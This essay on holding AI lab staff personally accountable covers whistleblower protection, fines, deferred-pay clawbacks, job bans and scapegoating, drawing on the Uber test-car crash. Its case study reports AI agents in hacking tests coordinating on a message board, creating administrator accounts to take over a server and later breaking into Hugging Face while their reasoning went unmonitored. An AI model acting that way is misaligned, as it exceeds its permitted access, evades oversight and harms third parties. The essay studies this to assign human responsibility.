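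The most relevant US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect independent contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no specific AI law.

### Penalties for highly paid people

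| Penalty | Who could impose it on lab staff now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a bonus or of shares not yet paid out | The employer, or the board for executives, if contracts allow it | Senior managers may spare one another |
| Bar from the post | The employer, within its own company | The person can do the same job at a rival |
| Fine | Chinese regulators under cybersecurity law; neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act provides for one | Small beside total pay, and the company may refund it |

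A fine might barely affect a senior person at an AI lab. The British regulator set the fine on TSB's technology chief at 15% of his annual income, before a discount. Fifteen percent of the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness would be $83,250. If that person also had $5 million in shares due the following year, losing a fifth of them would cost $1 million.

Withholding future pay is also simpler than reclaiming past pay. California generally forbids employers from taking back wages they have already paid, so a lab there should defer part of an executive's bonus for several years and state in the contract when the board can cancel it. The board should decide penalties for executives, not the chief executive, who may have made the disputed decision with them.

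People would probably fear a ban from similar jobs more than any other penalty, but such a ban needs a law. Labs that privately agreed not to hire someone might break competition law, and the person would have no tribunal to appeal to. Legislators should reserve the ban for concealment and repeated serious failures, as American drug regulators do when they disqualify clinical investigators.

An employee who is fined may lose nothing if an insurer or the company pays. British financial firms are not allowed to pay a regulator's fine for an employee, or to buy insurance that does, though they can insure the cost of a legal defence. Delaware, by contrast, lets companies cover fines on staff who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, so unless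 a new law said otherwise, OpenAI or Anthropic might have to reimburse a careless test lead for a fine.

In the United States, listed companies must reclaim executives' bonuses that were based on wrong accounts, and they may not compensate the executives for the loss. An AI rule could likewise ban companies from refunding lost pay but let them pay for lawyers, since defending a case could ruin a junior engineer even if they won. A company might still make up the loss with a bigger bonus the next year, so the board or regulator would need to see later pay as well.

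Good safety staff may refuse a job that carries these risks, but they also leave jobs that don't. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, and its head of safety have left. It also quotes Jan Leike, who quit in 2024, accusing the company of ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. These departures don't show how staff would react to personal penalties, but they suggest that some care a lot about having influence. A post with written power to stop a test, a budget and a paid legal defence might therefore attract people despite the penalty.

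### Scapegoating and the Uber test car

Critics of individual accountability worry that companies will use it to scapegoat junior staff. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The closest precedent comes from testing self-driving cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, had warned executives by email about the safety of the test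 programme.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The crash investigators had also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators.

Vasquez was at fault, but the people who had reduced the crew and received the warning faced no charges. A lab could guard against the same result by requiring investigators to complete their findings about whoever set the staffing, controls and deadlines before anyone could penalise the person on shift. The person on shift should also have the right to see the evidence and respond to it.

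### The on-call responder

Suppose OpenAI had already had a reasonable-steps rule and a 24-hour safe harbour on 27 June, when its on-call staff learned of the agents' message board but advised that the run could continue. They were answering an alert for a port sweep, in which an agent tries many network entrances to see which are open.

There was stronger evidence on the server, where agents had created two administrator accounts the previous evening, according to OpenAI's chronology. One was called "karchive7dee-admin". Checking the list of administrators might have exposed the takeover more than a week before staff found it. Whether the responder should have checked depends on what they could see and what their instructions required.

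| Fact to establish | Suggests fault | Suggests no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the shift | A written rule required a stop when agents moved between systems | No rule, or a rule that treated such activity as normal in hacking tests |
| Access | The responder could list the server's administrators and ignored a prompt to check | The responder had no access, or no reason to suspect a takeover |
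| History | The responder knew that agents had reached the internet in May | Nobody had passed this on |
| Power | The responder could stop the run alone | Only the research team could stop it |
| Record | The responder left the message board out of the shift log to avoid trouble | The log described it, but leaders didn't read the log |

On the published facts, the responder would probably face no penalty. If the responder described the message board in the shift log within 24 hours, the safe harbour would also cover an honest misjudgement. Deliberately leaving the board out of the log would remove that protection. If the log was complete and nobody read it, the head of incident response would have to explain why.

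The advice also had limited consequences. The break-in at Hugging Face came from tests launched after the restart, through a different flaw, and not from the run that continued. OpenAI notes that some of the later agents had been trained while the earlier message board existed, so an earlier stop might have helped indirectly, but a responder on 27 June could hardly have foreseen that.

### The executive who refused more monitoring

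Suppose one of the executives who received the employees' emails had the power to pay for more monitoring but refused because of the release schedule. The published accounts don't identify who replied or describe in detail what the employees asked for.

The executive had time to think and a written warning, neither of which the responder had. That makes the case stronger, though it doesn't settle it. An investigator would want to know:

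- whether the employees described a specific gap, such as hacking tests with nobody reading the agents' reasoning, or a general unease
- what the extra monitoring would have cost, in money and in delay
- whether the executive asked a security expert before refusing
- whether some other protection was in place
- whether the executive reconsidered after the server compromise of 5 July.

Suppose the employees had asked for OpenAI's existing reasoning monitors to cover hacking tests, which would have meant a week's delay, and the executive had refused without asking anyone. The refusal would probably fail the reasonable-steps test, because the company already had the technology and the danger was serious. If the emails had been vague, and the executive had ordered a review and arranged monitoring for some of the riskiest tests, the decision might have been reasonable even though it turned out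 badly.

Investigators would have to guard against hindsight. The fair test of an executive's decision is what a competent executive would have done on the day the email arrived. OpenAI had paused the release of GPT-6.1 by the end of September, according to 杨, so it evidently could delay a release, but a company that has just broken into another firm's servers will accept delays that looked excessive in the spring.

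Promptly reporting the July break-in would not excuse the executive's refusal of monitoring. Otherwise an executive could turn down every request for monitoring and then claim immunity by being the first to report the resulting incident. The executive should still get some leniency for reporting, or they would have a reason to delay telling the victim. They don't need much, because employees knew about the warning and could reveal it, so concealment was already risky.

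If the executive was at fault, the board could cancel part of their deferred pay and remove them from the post. If the executive had also told the employees to stop putting such concerns in writing, that would be concealment, and a regulator that can bar them from similar jobs should take over the case.
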